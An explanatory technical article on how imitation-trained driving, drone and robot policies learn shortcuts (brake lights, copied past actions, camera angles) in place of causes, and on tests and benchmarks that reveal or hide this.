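# Testing whether driving and drone policies rely on causes or shortcuts

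## What does it mean for a policy to rely on a cause and not a shortcut?

Many current self-driving cars and autonomous drones use a neural network that has learned from examples how to turn sensor data into movement. Researchers call this learned function a policy. It takes observations, such as camera images and the vehicle's speed, and outputs either an action (steer, brake, climb) or a short planned path that a separate controller follows.

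Policies are commonly trained by behavioral cloning, in which an expert performs the task while a recorder stores each observation and the action the expert took. The expert may be a human driver or pilot, or a computer program with full knowledge of a simulated world. A network learns from these recordings, by supervised learning, to predict the action from the observation. The recordings don't include the expert's reasons for acting. Any pattern that helps predict the action therefore lowers the training error, even if it only correlates with the action and played no part in the expert's decision. A policy that relies on such correlations can score well on recorded data and then fail when it controls a vehicle or drone.

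### The car with the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about a car. Two networks of the same design learn from the same recorded drives. One receives an image of the windshield and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver presses the brake, so it is on in almost every frame in which the driver is braking. The network that receives the full image learns to brake when the light is on, while the other learns to brake for a pedestrian in the road. Both fit the training data, but only the second, which has less information, drives well. The paper's measurements come from other tasks.

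The fault stays hidden as long as the policy is tested on recordings. In this kind of test, called open-loop, the policy's output does not change what it observes next. A frame from the middle of a stop shows the brake light on because the human driver had already pressed the pedal, so a policy that relies on the light correctly predicts braking. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions affect what it observes next. When a pedestrian steps out, the light is off and only the policy's own braking could switch it on, so a policy that relies on the light does not brake. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes this combination of low open-loop error and poor closed-loop driving as the typical result of causal confusion, in which an imitating policy relies on correlates of the expert's action instead of its causes.

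Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy sees in training and those it meets in use. In the brake-light car, replacing the driver is enough to cause it, even if the road and weather stay the same, though people usually picture a new city or a snowstorm.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data hold 10,000 frames with 100 pedestrian encounters, each lasting 20 frames. The expert brakes in exactly the frames that have a pedestrian in the path. The light comes on one frame after the expert starts to brake and goes off one frame after the expert stops. Pedestrian and light then agree in 9,800 frames, or 98%. Compare a policy that brakes for pedestrians with one that brakes for the light:

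| Pedestrian in path | Brake light | Frames | Expert | Pedestrian policy | Light policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 1,900 | brakes | brakes | brakes |
| yes | off | 100 | brakes | brakes | drives on |
| no | on | 100 | drives on | drives on | brakes |
| no | off | 7,900 | drives on | drives on | drives on |

The pedestrian policy matches the expert in 100% of frames and the light policy in 98%. A little noise in the recordings, such as a driver who reacts late or a pedestrian half hidden by a van, could easily erase this gap.

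If a coin toss sets the light in each frame, regardless of what is on the road, the pedestrian policy still chooses correctly every time, but the light policy is right only half the time. The two policies do opposite things whenever the light doesn't match whether a pedestrian is present.

On the original data, the light policy also gets the first frame of every encounter wrong, which is the only frame in which the car has to begin braking. When the policy controls a moving car with the light off, it stops for none of the 100 pedestrians. In closed loop it behaves exactly like a policy that never brakes, though such a policy would match the expert in only 80% of the recorded frames.

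### How a cue can be useful without being a cause

A causal feature is a property of the scene that would change the correct action if only that property changed. The pedestrian is a causal feature, but the light is not, because switching it on above an empty road does not create a reason to stop. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct action in the training data but is not a reason for it.

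Networks pick up shortcuts because shortcuts carry real information about the training data. Some cues, like the brake light, are informative because they are effects of the action, and others because of how the examples were produced. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judging by shape, judging by position, or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to judge by position. New pictures from the same source, however many, could not reveal this, because all three rules work on them too. It showed only on pictures that broke the link between position and shape, where the network's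 accuracy fell to chance.

A driving policy from 2025 relied on a shortcut much like the brake light. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planner in the CARLA driving simulator on demonstrations by a rule-based program. The program starts to steer around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, so in the training data the road was nearly always clear when the car had already turned outward. They then rotated the car by hand while traffic was still coming. At roughly 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planner's predicted speed jumped to normal driving speed. The car's heading is an effect of the program's decision to go, but the planner treated it as evidence that going was safe.

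Heading matters for steering, because a car that points outward has to steer differently from one that points straight ahead. The same input can be a causal feature for steering and a shortcut for speed, so calling an input "causal" or "spurious" makes sense only relative to a particular decision.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

A policy relies on causes if its output depends on the same inputs as the correct action does. Checking this requires identifying both sets of inputs and comparing them.

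We can establish what a policy's output depends on without a theory of good driving, because it is a fact about the network. To find out, we intervene, which means deliberately changing one factor while holding the others fixed and seeing what depends on it. In the formal definition that Pfrommer and colleagues use, an intervention replaces the rule that normally determines a variable, for instance with a constant, which disconnects the variable from its usual causes. For example, setting the brake light by hand disconnects it from the pedal. Observing that the policy brakes whenever the light is on would prove little, because in ordinary driving the pedestrian is there as well.

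Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, an audit method for trained driving planners, write the dependence on one object as

r_i = ‖ f(Q, e) − f_∖i(Q, e) ‖

Here f is the planner, Q is the set of objects it has detected, and e is the state of the ego vehicle (the one the policy controls). The second term is the path planned after the auditor removes object i. A large r_i means that removing object i changes the planned path a lot.

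Holding everything else fixed is hard. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use "fat-hand", a term from causal modeling, for an intervention that changes other relevant things along with its target. For example, removing a pedestrian from a photograph can leave a smear on the road, and a policy might react to the smear instead of the pedestrian's absence.

The task determines what the correct action depends on, so probing the network can't reveal it, and a test needs an outside standard. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses human judgment. It calls a road user non-causal if deleting it would not change the path the self-driving car took. Five people reviewed each 20-second recording and marked every road user they thought influenced the car, and a single vote was enough to count as causal. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene qualified.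 Most of these had all five votes, but 24% had only one, so people often disagree about which road users matter. The instructions settled other cases by convention. In a queue of five cars, labelers had to mark only the car directly ahead, although braking at the front of the queue would eventually affect the self-driving car too.

Guo and colleagues use a formula instead. It scores each object by its overlap with the corridor the car is about to drive through or by the time left until a collision, whichever gives the higher score, and multiplies the result by a weight for the type of object and by the detector's confidence. The formula is consistent and needs no labelers, but it still depends on its designers' judgments. For example, multiplying by confidence makes a real pedestrian count as less relevant if the detector barely registers them, which is strange for a measure of what matters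 on the road. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have firm expectations about it.

Removing one thing at a time can also mislead. Roelofs and colleagues give the case of two pedestrians who both block the car's path. The car must still stop if either one is removed, so a one-at-a-time test finds that neither matters. It would also find that a policy that correctly stops for the pair depends on neither pedestrian. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out that the Roelofs benchmark has the reverse problem, because labelers judged road users individually but the test deletes all the non-causal ones together, and a group can matter even when no member does alone. The definition of a causal feature given above has the same gap, because it covers only what happens "if it alone were changed". When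 a scene contains redundant reasons for an action, a tester has to remove sets of objects as well as single ones.

People usually care about whether the two sets match, and answering that requires both of the other answers. Guo and colleagues showed this on artificial scenes, using a mock planner with two built-in shortcuts. It braked for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards too. Flagging objects that strongly influenced the plan gave a precision of 0.34, because real hazards influence the plan too. Flagging physically irrelevant objects gave 0.19, because the scenes were full of trees that the planner already ignored. Flagging objects that were both influential and irrelevant gave 0.95. Because the team planted the shortcuts itself, the 0.95 doesn't show how accurate the method would be on real planners, but either criterion alone would fail there for the same reasons.

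A mismatch can mean that a policy responds to things it should ignore, or that it misses things that should affect its plan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately, because a policy that doesn't respond to pedestrians at all gets a perfect score for not overreacting to harmless ones. Its failure shows up only in the other measure, which tests whether seeing a pedestrian in the way makes the plan safer.

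### Reliance comes in degrees

Few trained networks will rely on only the cause or only the shortcut, as the two policies in the worked example do. Partial reliance on a shortcut can still cause a complete failure, though a different one. Suppose a third policy sets its braking force to 0.7 times the pedestrian input plus 0.3 times the light input, each being 0 or 1. Its average error on the training frames is 0.006 on a scale where full braking is 1. Removing the pedestrian changes its output by 0.7 and switching the light changes it by 0.3, so it relies on both, but more on the pedestrian. In closed loop, it brakes for pedestrians. But once the pedestrian has gone, the light is still on, so the policy keeps braking at 0.3, which keeps the light on. The car slows to a halt and stays there.

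A partial remedy can leave a policy in this state. Pfrommer and colleagues note that one existing approach, which pushes a policy to attend to several objects in the scene, reduces but does not eliminate its attention to a misleading cue.

If reliance is a quantity, it needs a scale, because a plan that moves by 20 centimeters means little by itself. Testers have chosen different yardsticks:

- Yang and colleagues compare how far the plan moves when they erase a pedestrian with how far it moves when they darken the image to look like night. A policy that uses the pedestrian and ignores the lighting should move much further for the pedestrian.
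- *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) concerns policies built on pretrained vision-language models, which can state a reason for their plan in words. The test removes the object named in that reason and expresses the change in the plan relative to the change from blanking the camera.
- Guo and colleagues compare relevant objects with irrelevant ones. For SparseDrive, a planner trained on real driving data, the average relevant road user had about 9.5 times the influence of the average irrelevant one.

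Some irrelevant road users influenced SparseDrive's plan much more than the average irrelevant one did. In a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046 in relative terms). This comparison overstates the influence of irrelevant road users because it sets the maximum of a large group against an average, but the influence is still there. It has little effect on an ordinary open-loop score. When the auditors suppressed the road users that their method had flagged, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.89 to 0.96 meters.

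### The kinds of test

Four kinds of test recur in work on driving and drone policies.

| Test | What the tester does | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings | Runs the policy in closed loop somewhere unlike the training site | Does the policy still work without the cues of the old site? | Which features it uses |
| Removed input | Withholds a whole input, such as the camera | Does the output, or the score, need that input? | What within the input matters |
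| Edited object | Erases, adds or moves one thing and queries the policy again | Does the output depend on that thing? | Whether it should |
| Visualization | Draws a map of the regions that supposedly mattered | Which dependencies are worth testing? | Whether they exist |

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to fly drones to a target in the woods, then tested each network in new surroundings, with 40 flights on an urban lawn and 40 on a brick patio. A drone that reaches a red camping chair on the patio did not need the trees to get there. But the flight does not show whether the drone relied on the chair's color, its shape or something else about it, because moving to a new site changes many things at once.

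Blanking the camera of a finished policy shows how much that policy depends on the camera. If the network is retrained without the camera, the experiment instead tests the benchmark, because it shows whether a high score requires current images. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) retrained part of a planner to work from stored impressions of earlier drives at the same location, with no current images. It scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, against 93.7 for the original planner with its cameras. The original may well use its cameras to watch the traffic, but the result shows that a policy can score high on NAVSIM, which judges a single four-second plan per scene, without doing so.

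Editing an object is the closest of the four to setting the brake light by hand. A counterfactual edit changes an object in the input scene and then queries the policy again. It is the most specific test of what the output depends on, but it covers only one object at a time, and someone has to think of the right object to edit.

Saliency maps and attention maps can help with that choice. They color each region of an image by its supposed importance to the network's output, so a bright patch on the dashboard would be a good reason to try covering the brake light. Atrey and colleagues compared such maps with deliberate changes to the state of Atari games and concluded that the maps are better suited to exploring than to explaining. On that view, a map supplies a hypothesis about the policy, which has to be tested with an intervention.

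## Why do imitation-trained policies learn shortcuts that test error does not reveal?

A policy that relies on a brake light passes a test on held-out recordings because the same expert made them. But that doesn't explain why misleading cues are so common in driving and flying, or why a network would use one instead of the real cause when both are visible.

### The past as a common cause

In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the policy receives an observation X at each moment, and the expert takes an action A. X contains many variables. Some influence the action, and the rest, called nuisance variables, do not. The previous observation and action, together called Z, influence everything in X. Z is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can make two things correlate even though neither affects the other. For example, the brake light and the braking coincide because the pedestrian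 who made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still in the road.

Behavioral cloning learns p(A | X), the probability of an action given what the expert observed. To cope with distribution shift, a policy needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of the expert's action if somebody set X by hand. The two differ widely in the earlier example with 10,000 frames. The driver brakes in 95% of the frames with the light on and in about 1% of the frames with it off. If a coin toss sets the light, the driver brakes in 20% of frames whether the light is on or off, because 20% of frames have a pedestrian in the path.

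Under mild assumptions, de Haan and colleagues prove that a learner whose predictions match the expert's for every possible setting of X must have the expert's causal graph. When someone sets X by hand, the action can vary only with the variables that influence it, so a learner with a different graph will mispredict the expert's action in at least one setting. But a car meets only some settings, and a policy with a slightly wrong graph might handle all of those. How much harm a particular wrong arrow in the graph does has to be measured by experiment.

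Better analysis of the recordings might not find the correct causal graph. The usual statistical test for a cause checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the past is known. The team tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. Two variables cause the expert's action, and the team added the expert's previous action as a nuisance variable. Taken singly, the two causes carry 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance variable carries 0.65. Given the past, these figures drop to 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes and 0.027 for the nuisance variable, because the past almost completely determines the present in this simulator. The test would therefore reject all three variables as causes, and the nuisance variable retains the most information.

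### More information, less reward

To measure the harm, de Haan and colleagues built two versions of each of five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version, the policy's input also includes the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit drawn on the game screen. In the original version, random noise replaces the extra number, and the game screen has no digit. The networks and demonstrations are otherwise the same.

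All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more training demonstrations, the original policies approached the expert's reward, while the confounded policies needed many more to catch up or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower held-out loss than the original but still earned less reward. Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted policy would do worse on held-out demonstrations.

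A digit on a Pong screen is artificial, so the paper also reproduces a table of driving results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it drove worse. It covered a distance of 144.92, against 268.95 without the history, and averaged 6.49 collisions (±5.72), against 3.38 (±2.55). De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is prevalent in realistic settings, which seems too strong for this table alone. The collision counts vary widely, and although the pattern matches the one in Pong, the table does not show what the policy took from the history, so causal confusion is an inference.

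### Searching for the causes by intervention

The remedy in the same paper is also a test of the diagnosis. It begins by training one network to act as many policies. A mask G holds a 0 or a 1 for each of the n input variables. For every training example, the program draws a random mask, blanks the inputs marked 0, and gives the network the remaining inputs together with the mask:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

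Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, each mask selects a policy that can use only the inputs marked 1, which gives 2ⁿ candidate policies.

The search then runs one of these policies for an episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression that predicts reward from the entries of the mask. The next mask is more likely to include inputs with high weights in the regression. Pong has 30 inputs and so more than a billion masks, but the regression needs only one weight per input and a constant, because it assumes that each input affects the reward independently of the others. If an expert is available, the search can instead collect the expert's actions for the observations on which the candidate policies disagree most.

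In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs brought the reward close to that of the original version within tens of episodes, and the chosen masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. In Pong, the search kept the ball and paddles and dropped the digit. In MountainCar and Hopper, the same training method earned clearly lower rewards when no input was masked at the end. This is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the comparison of losses, because the demonstrations stayed the same and the gain came from hiding the misleading input.

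The method depends on inputs that separate causes from nuisances. When the team mixed MountainCar's three variables by a fixed rotation, the reward after the search fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images are mixtures of this kind, so for the Atari games the team first trained another network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Expert queries did not work on those games. On a real road, trial runs would require letting policies based on wrong hypotheses control the car.

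### Copying the last action

The previous action is the nuisance variable in all five of these tasks. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that it is also the usual nuisance variable when nobody adds it on purpose. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can recover past actions from its observations. Two successive camera frames can be enough, because the change between them shows whether the car was moving.

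Suppose a recording has 200 frames. The car waits at a red light for the first 120, then the light turns green and the driver accelerates for the remaining 80. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only in the frame where the driver switches from brake to throttle, so its accuracy is 99.5%. In closed loop, where the policy controls the car, it repeats its own last action instead, so it keeps braking after the light turns green and the car never moves.

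Suppose a second policy looks at the traffic light but misreads it in 2% of frames because of glare. It scores 98% and sets off almost as soon as the light changes, yet test error ranks it below the copier. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that training favors copying when the good policy's error on the demonstrations is larger than the share of frames in which the expert's action changes unpredictably. Here those figures are 2% and 0.5%. They acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some other policy might combine good driving with an even lower error. But it explains why a network might ignore a visible cause, because reading the cause from pixels is hard, while copying is easy and almost always right.

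Camera-based driving meets both conditions. CARLA100 is a dataset of 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator by a rule-based program. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that the squared change in the steering and acceleration commands is below 0.001 in 68.8% of CARLA100's frames. Many failures of their baseline policy were cars that stopped for an obstacle and never restarted, so they ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues had already described this failure as the "inertia problem" in 2019.

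In 2020, Wen and colleagues first looked for evidence that policies that fail in this way copy their previous actions. They trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone, and the clone was more predictable in all six simulated robot tasks they tried. Some of the cloned robots never started to move. A clone might also be more predictable because it smooths out an expert's jitter, so this evidence is only suggestive.

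Chuang and colleagues took frames in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced the earlier frames in its input with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The policy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 16.18% for a policy the team had designed not to copy. The replacement also freezes the other traffic, and a car ahead that suddenly seems parked could be a good reason to brake. The figures are therefore better for comparing policies than for measuring how often a policy is purely copying.

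### Making the copy less attractive

That policy has a separate memory module, which learns to predict the change in the expert's action rather than the action itself. Knowing the previous action is then much less useful, because the module has to find whatever made the expert change course. The policy combines the module's features with the current frame. In dense traffic in its training town, it completed an average of 52.0 test drives, compared with 34.1 for the baseline.

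Wen and colleagues (2020) instead train a second network, an adversary, to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to prevent this. Because the previous action is often still the right one, the adversary also receives the current action, so that the policy is not trained to discard information the two actions share. In Hopper, adding the adversary raised the policy's error on held-out demonstrations from 0.0009 to 0.0095, so selecting by that error would have favored the policy trained without it. Yet the adversary also raised the reward from 293 to 683, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

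The 2021 paper gives more weight to the frames that a copier gets wrong. In the traffic-light example, counting the single frame of change five times raises the copier's error to 5 out of 204, or about 2.5%, which is higher than the error of the policy with the glare problem. But with very high weights, some policies no longer stayed in their lane.

The table shows the percentage of test drives each policy completed in dense CARLA traffic. DAgger runs the policy, has the expert label the observations the policy reaches, and retrains the policy on them.

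| Policy | Car's speed given as input | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current frame and six earlier ones | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| The same, with DAgger (120,000 expert labels) | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| The same, with changes of action weighted up | 43.4 | 36.8 |

Earlier frames lower the policy's success when it is given its speed and raise it when speed is withheld. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is going, so a policy without a speed reading needs earlier frames. Once it has the speed, the earlier frames in this benchmark mostly give it an opportunity to copy the previous action. Wen and colleagues infer that the benchmark gives a policy little reason to combine information over time because its training traffic is mostly light. The result therefore doesn't show that one frame is enough for driving in general. Even with speed withheld, where history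 is clearly useful, discouraging copying raised success by another 11 points.

### When the image gives away the instruction

Vision-language-action models receive an instruction along with the image, and they can learn a similar shortcut and neglect the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain why for robot arms in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*. A demonstration contains many images and actions but only one instruction, and the instruction can often be guessed from the image. If a drawer is in view, the task is probably to open or close it.

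Write a for the action, l for the instruction and v for the image. H(l | v) is the average uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen the image. I(a; l | v) is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the image is known, and it obeys

I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v)

because uncertainty can't be negative. The same quantity equals H(a | v) − H(a | v, l), which is the extra training loss of the best policy that ignores the instruction. If the image almost settles the instruction, ignoring it costs almost nothing.

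For example, suppose that 95% of training images allow only one instruction and the other 5% allow two that are equally likely. H(l | v) is then 0.05 bits, so a policy that never reads the instruction loses at most 0.05 bits per frame. But it would have to guess in every ambiguous scene, and it would do the usual task when a user asks for an unusual one. Similarly, a driving policy could ignore its navigation command with little loss, since only one command makes sense on most stretches of road.

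The inequality shows that relying on the shortcut can add little error, but not that a network will learn to rely on it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* with two simulated robot-arm tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle during training. They then swapped the angles, so that the instruction called for one task and the camera angle matched the other. Some models performed the task that matched the angle in nearly every trial, while SmolVLA, a small model, never did, although all had trained on the same demonstrations. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language component with an older version raised the rate at which it followed the angle from 0% to 45%. Whether a policy uses an available shortcut therefore depends partly on the pretrained model it is built on.

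### Training the language shortcut away

Gerigk and colleagues propose a remedy called task scrubbing, which resembles the copycat adversary. A classifier predicts the task from the model's visual features, and training changes the features to make that prediction harder. The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Followed the camera angle in crossed trials | Succeeded in crossed trials | Succeeded in trained pairings |
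|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA with older component | 45 → 0 | 4 → 64 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, yet before scrubbing (its first row) it failed in 90% of crossed trials, so a policy that ignores the angle can still fail the task. The average for π0.5 combines two training runs in which scrubbing worked with a third that still followed the angle about 90% of the time. Because the team chose the strength of scrubbing for each model partly by its success in crossed trials, the results show what the method can do for someone who already knows the shortcut.

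After scrubbing, a simple classifier trained on the finished model's visual features could still identify which task the camera angle went with, so the cue was still present even though the policy had stopped acting on it. Gerigk and colleagues think the visual signal kept shifting during training, which made the instruction the more consistent signal. Finding a cue inside a network does not prove that the network's output depends on it.

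In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained an encoder, a network that summarizes video clips, to give the same summary when they changed a clip's viewpoint, background or image quality. They then trained a policy to predict the summary of the near future and base its action partly on that prediction. In another crossed test of tasks and camera angles, an ordinary policy never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73, where 0 is best. Their policy succeeded in 58% of trials and scored 0.05.

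The controls help show that insensitivity to viewpoint removed the shortcut and that predicting the future was not necessary for this. When the policy predicted the future in ordinary video features, which still contained the viewpoint, it never succeeded and scored 0.65. With the same architecture and augmented data but the viewpoint separated out, success rose to 44% and the score fell to 0.06. On a physical robot, a version that used the summary of the present instead of the future also eliminated the shortcut.

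These successes support the diagnosis, because the policies improved when training made the misleading cue less usable. They don't show that a network can identify the misleading cue from demonstrations alone. Gerigk and colleagues supplied task labels and knew that the visual cue was irrelevant. Kim and colleagues supplied a list of changes that should not matter, and changing the viewpoint of a clip while keeping its content is itself an intervention. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have the person demonstrating a task put physical markers on the objects that matter and describe them in words. All three methods rely on knowledge from outside the recorded actions, and none has been shown here to work on a car or a drone. A cue that is irrelevant to a robot arm, such as a change in the background, may matter a great deal on a road.

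### Is this ordinary compounding error?

An older and simpler explanation for why clones fail in closed loop requires no shortcut. Every clone makes small mistakes, and a mistake takes the vehicle somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the clone makes larger ones. If mistakes occur at random in 0.5% of frames, the chance of at least one in 200 frames is already 63%.

Compounding error does not fully explain these failures. If it did, policies with fewer errors on held-out recordings would generally perform better, because they would leave the expert's path less often. In Pong, Hopper and GTA V, the policies with fewer such errors performed worse. The standard remedies for compounding error also failed to close the gap in CARLA. One remedy is to disturb the expert while recording, so that the data include recoveries from mistakes. The CARLA100 data already included such disturbances, along with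 views from extra cameras, but the policy with six earlier frames still did worse than the one with none when both knew the car's speed. Adding 120,000 expert labels through DAgger raised its success only from 33.0% to 35.2%.

The older explanation is partly right, because a shortcut of this kind causes failures through the same feedback that makes ordinary errors compound. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger could overcome the added nuisance variable, though it needed hundreds of expert labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. They also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which lets the policy act and trains it to produce behavior that resembles the expert's. In Hopper, this method learned about equally well with and without the nuisance variable. Both methods train on the consequences of the policy's own actions, where a copied action is no longer a good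 prediction. Causal confusion explains why the errors occur where they do and why an extra input can make them worse.

The two accounts also differ on what more data would do. In the traffic-light example, a copier can't get below 0.5% error, but a policy that reads the light can keep improving. With enough varied recordings, the better policy should eventually have lower training error too, which is consistent with the confounded policies that caught up after many more demonstrations. But if every recording of a task comes from the same camera angle, more recordings from that angle will never separate the angle from the task.

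Noise can cause another error that more data won't fix. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) considers recorded actions that combine the expert's intention with a disturbance the expert didn't notice. If the disturbance lasts, as a steady wind might for a drone, the recent past helps predict it. A cloned policy then learns to predict the intention plus the expected disturbance, and reproduces both as if the expert had meant them. The paper's method estimates the expert's intention using only the history from before the current disturbance began, which requires some idea of how long disturbances last.

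When a policy copies the expert's last action, the recordings contain evidence of the fault, but averaging the error hides it. In 2021, Wen and colleagues separated held-out CARLA frames where the expert's action changed unpredictably from all the others. A policy that was also given earlier frames had a larger error than a single-frame policy at the changes and a smaller one everywhere else. Because the changes are rare, its average error was still lower. A developer can make this comparison without running the car, and the policy's mistakes cannot compound because the test uses only the expert's recordings. It works because the recordings include moments when the last action and the right action differ. If a shortcut agrees with the expert in every recorded frame, developers have to create situations where the two disagree.

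## Can a high driving score be earned without seeing the traffic?

A tester can check whether a driving benchmark requires attention to traffic by withholding information about other cars from a planner and measuring how much its score falls. If a planner that never sees other cars scores nearly as well as one that does, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a planner watches the traffic.

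### Planning from the speedometer

The first widely noticed results of this kind came from nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. Researchers commonly use it for open-loop tests, which measure how far the planned path lies from the human driver's path over the next three seconds and how often the planned path would hit something.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a plain three-layer network called AD-MLP on 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. It received no images. Its average error was 0.29 meters, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two camera-based planners. VAD had a lower collision rate (0.14% against 0.19%), but the difference is two or three of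 4,819 test samples. The command also revealed part of the answer, because it was "left" whenever the human driver moved more than two meters to the left in the next three seconds.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to using the car's recent positions as input, because a human driver had produced them. They removed these and kept only ego status, meaning the car's own motion and the driving command. The error was still only 0.35 meters. Driving straight ahead at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 meters, lower than UniAD's without ego status. This simple rule does well because 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead.

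The same team also tested a finished planner. When they fed VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. Halving its speed reading raised the error to 3.19 meters. Sensitivity to speed is not itself a fault, because a car's position in three seconds depends on its speed. The blank-image result is more worrying, and it is evidence about VAD as well as about nuScenes. VAD did make some use of its cameras, since without them its planned collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and it crossed the curb more often.

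A planner that has only ego status does poorly on harder recordings, even in open loop. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator and replayed real traffic there. AD-MLP, which uses only ego status, had an average open-loop error of 8.36 meters, against 0.89 for VAD, and completed 1% of the closed-loop tests.

### Replacing the cameras with memories

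The designers of NAVSIM, a newer benchmark built on real recordings, tried to close this shortcut. They removed scenes that a car moving at constant velocity handles well, and they stopped scoring similarity to the human path. The planner sees one recorded moment and outputs a four-second path. A simulator then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the score as

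PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, an at-fault crash can reduce the total score to zero. Slow driving lowers it much less. By the formula, a plan with zero for progress and full marks on everything else still earns 7/12, or about 58 out of 100.

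A network with only ego status scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, far below planners with cameras. Löwens and colleagues asked how much of the gap a planner could close by knowing the place but not the current traffic. They started from DrivoR, a planner that compresses its camera images into 64 scene tokens (lists of numbers that summarize the view), proposes several paths and picks the one it rates highest. Their version, MemoryDrivoR, works as follows:

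1. DrivoR's image network processes the training drives, and a memory bank stores the resulting tokens with the position and heading of the car.
2. At test time, the program looks up the car's position and retrieves up to ten memories from within 20 meters, at most one from each earlier drive.
3. A small network compresses each memory to eight tokens and adds where it was recorded relative to the car.
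4. DrivoR's planner, retrained briefly on such memories, receives these tokens in place of the current camera tokens.

Most of the memories come from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They can show the lanes, the crosswalks and how busy a place tends to be, but not which cars are there now or whether the light is red. MemoryDrivoR needs the car's exact location, which NAVSIM doesn't normally supply.

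| Input or driver | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | NAVSIMv1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |
| DrivoR with memories, no cameras | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with a detailed map, no cameras | 97.9 | 96.3 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
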